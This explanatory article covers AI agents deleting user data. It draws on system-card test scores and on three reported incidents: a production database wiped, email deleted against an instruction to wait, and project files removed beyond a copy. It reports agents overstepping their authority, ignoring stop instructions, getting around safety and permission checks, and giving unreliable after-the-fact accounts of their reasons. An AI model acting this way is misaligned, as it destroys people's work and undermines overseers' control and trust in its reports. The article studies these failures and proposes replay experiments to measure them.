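OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a direct test of data loss. The researchers place a user's changes and data where a model could overwrite them while working on a task. One score measures how well the model avoids overwriting them, and a second score also requires it to complete the task correctly.

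| Model | Avoids overwriting data | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

A model that did nothing would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote data in about one run in six and failed to complete the task correctly in nearly half of the others. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without them. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

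GPT-5.6 Sol did better where a written policy specified when to ask first. It scored 0.98 on asking for confirmation before financial transactions and 0.99 before important messages. Somebody had already identified these kinds of action as risky, whereas a user's unsaved changes could be in any file.

Training can change such behaviour quickly. In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

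In tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Analyses of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such analyses are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. They make it less likely that the model acted out of ignorance, at least in those cases, but a model could represent an action as forbidden without predicting that it will cause a permanent loss.

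Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a figure for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, from real work inside the company. Monitoring caught the model getting around safety checks or broken permission controls, or starting other agents with their permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Deleting a file by mistake would not count, so this figure can't be compared with the 19.2% from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon.

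### Three reported deletions

Case reports show that agents cause serious losses outside tests, but not how often, because nobody counts the similar tasks that ended well. The reports are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to post about a lost database than about one an agent left alone.

**The PocketOS database, April 2026.** PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. It did this in nine seconds, with a single request to the company's hosting provider. Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

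*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company recovered its data two days later. The deletion was therefore recoverable, though not by the agent. The agent had reportedly been told not to do anything destructive or irreversible without permission.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that deleting a database volume was "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", that it had done this to fix a problem with login details, and that it should have asked first. This explanation is good evidence that the model had learned how serious such deletions are in general, but weak evidence that it had connected this request with the live database before sending it. The agent wrote the explanation after the loss was known, and a language model can produce a plausible account of its reasons whatever led to the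 action.

Asking first would have been worthwhile even if the danger had seemed remote. If a question takes someone ten seconds to answer and the outage would last 30 hours (108,000 seconds), the agent should ask whenever the chance of causing the outage is above 1 in 10,800.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to a real email account. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email anyway and ignored messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) gives this account second-hand, based on Yue's posts.

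The same setup had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. The real inbox was probably too large for the model's working memory, and the instruction to wait was probably lost when the program condensed the earlier text. If so, the agent correctly predicted that the emails would be deleted, since it was trying to delete them, and better foresight wouldn't have helped because it no longer had the instruction to wait.

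Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, and it answered that it did and that it had violated the instruction. If the instruction was no longer in its memory during the deletions, this answer can't accurately describe its state at the time. The agent may have been agreeing with what Yue's question implied.

**A developer's project files, September 2026.** This case is known from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to correct a copy of the project and leave the original alone, and the first ten of eleven jobs went well.

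The copy contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the original files. While clearing out the copy, the agent treated these links as ordinary folders, followed them to the originals and deleted about 55,550 files, of which it was meant to delete only about 7,300. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes this to a clean-up script the agent had written, which didn't recognise the links. The deletion also removed the stored contents that Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, needed to restore the files.

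If this account is right, the agent misread the situation and so wrongly predicted that it would empty a disposable copy. Recognising that deletion is permanent wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because permanently deleting a disposable copy would have been fine. A filter makes a similar mistake when its encoder gives a steady stack and a wobbly one the same code.

Other reports describe similar accidents in less detail. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it. That also looks like a misreading. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that three developers said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files or live data. One said the damage began after the agent had finished the task.

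### Replaying the moment before a deletion

Developers could learn more from such accidents by replaying them. OpenAI already has a new model regenerate the last reply in past conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave in use. Anthropic also uses resampling in a test of destructiveness. For the PocketOS case, an experimenter could rebuild the systems as they were just before the request, let the model continue a thousand times and count the deletions, which would give a deletion rate for that one situation.

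The experimenter could then tell the model in half the runs that a separate backup exists. If it deleted the database equally often either way, the chance of recovery apparently would not affect its choice. In further runs, the experimenter could stop the model just before it sent the request and ask what the request would delete. If it usually named the live database, a failure to predict the result probably did not cause the deletions in the other runs. The experimenter would have to question separate copies of the model, because the question alone might keep it from deleting the database.
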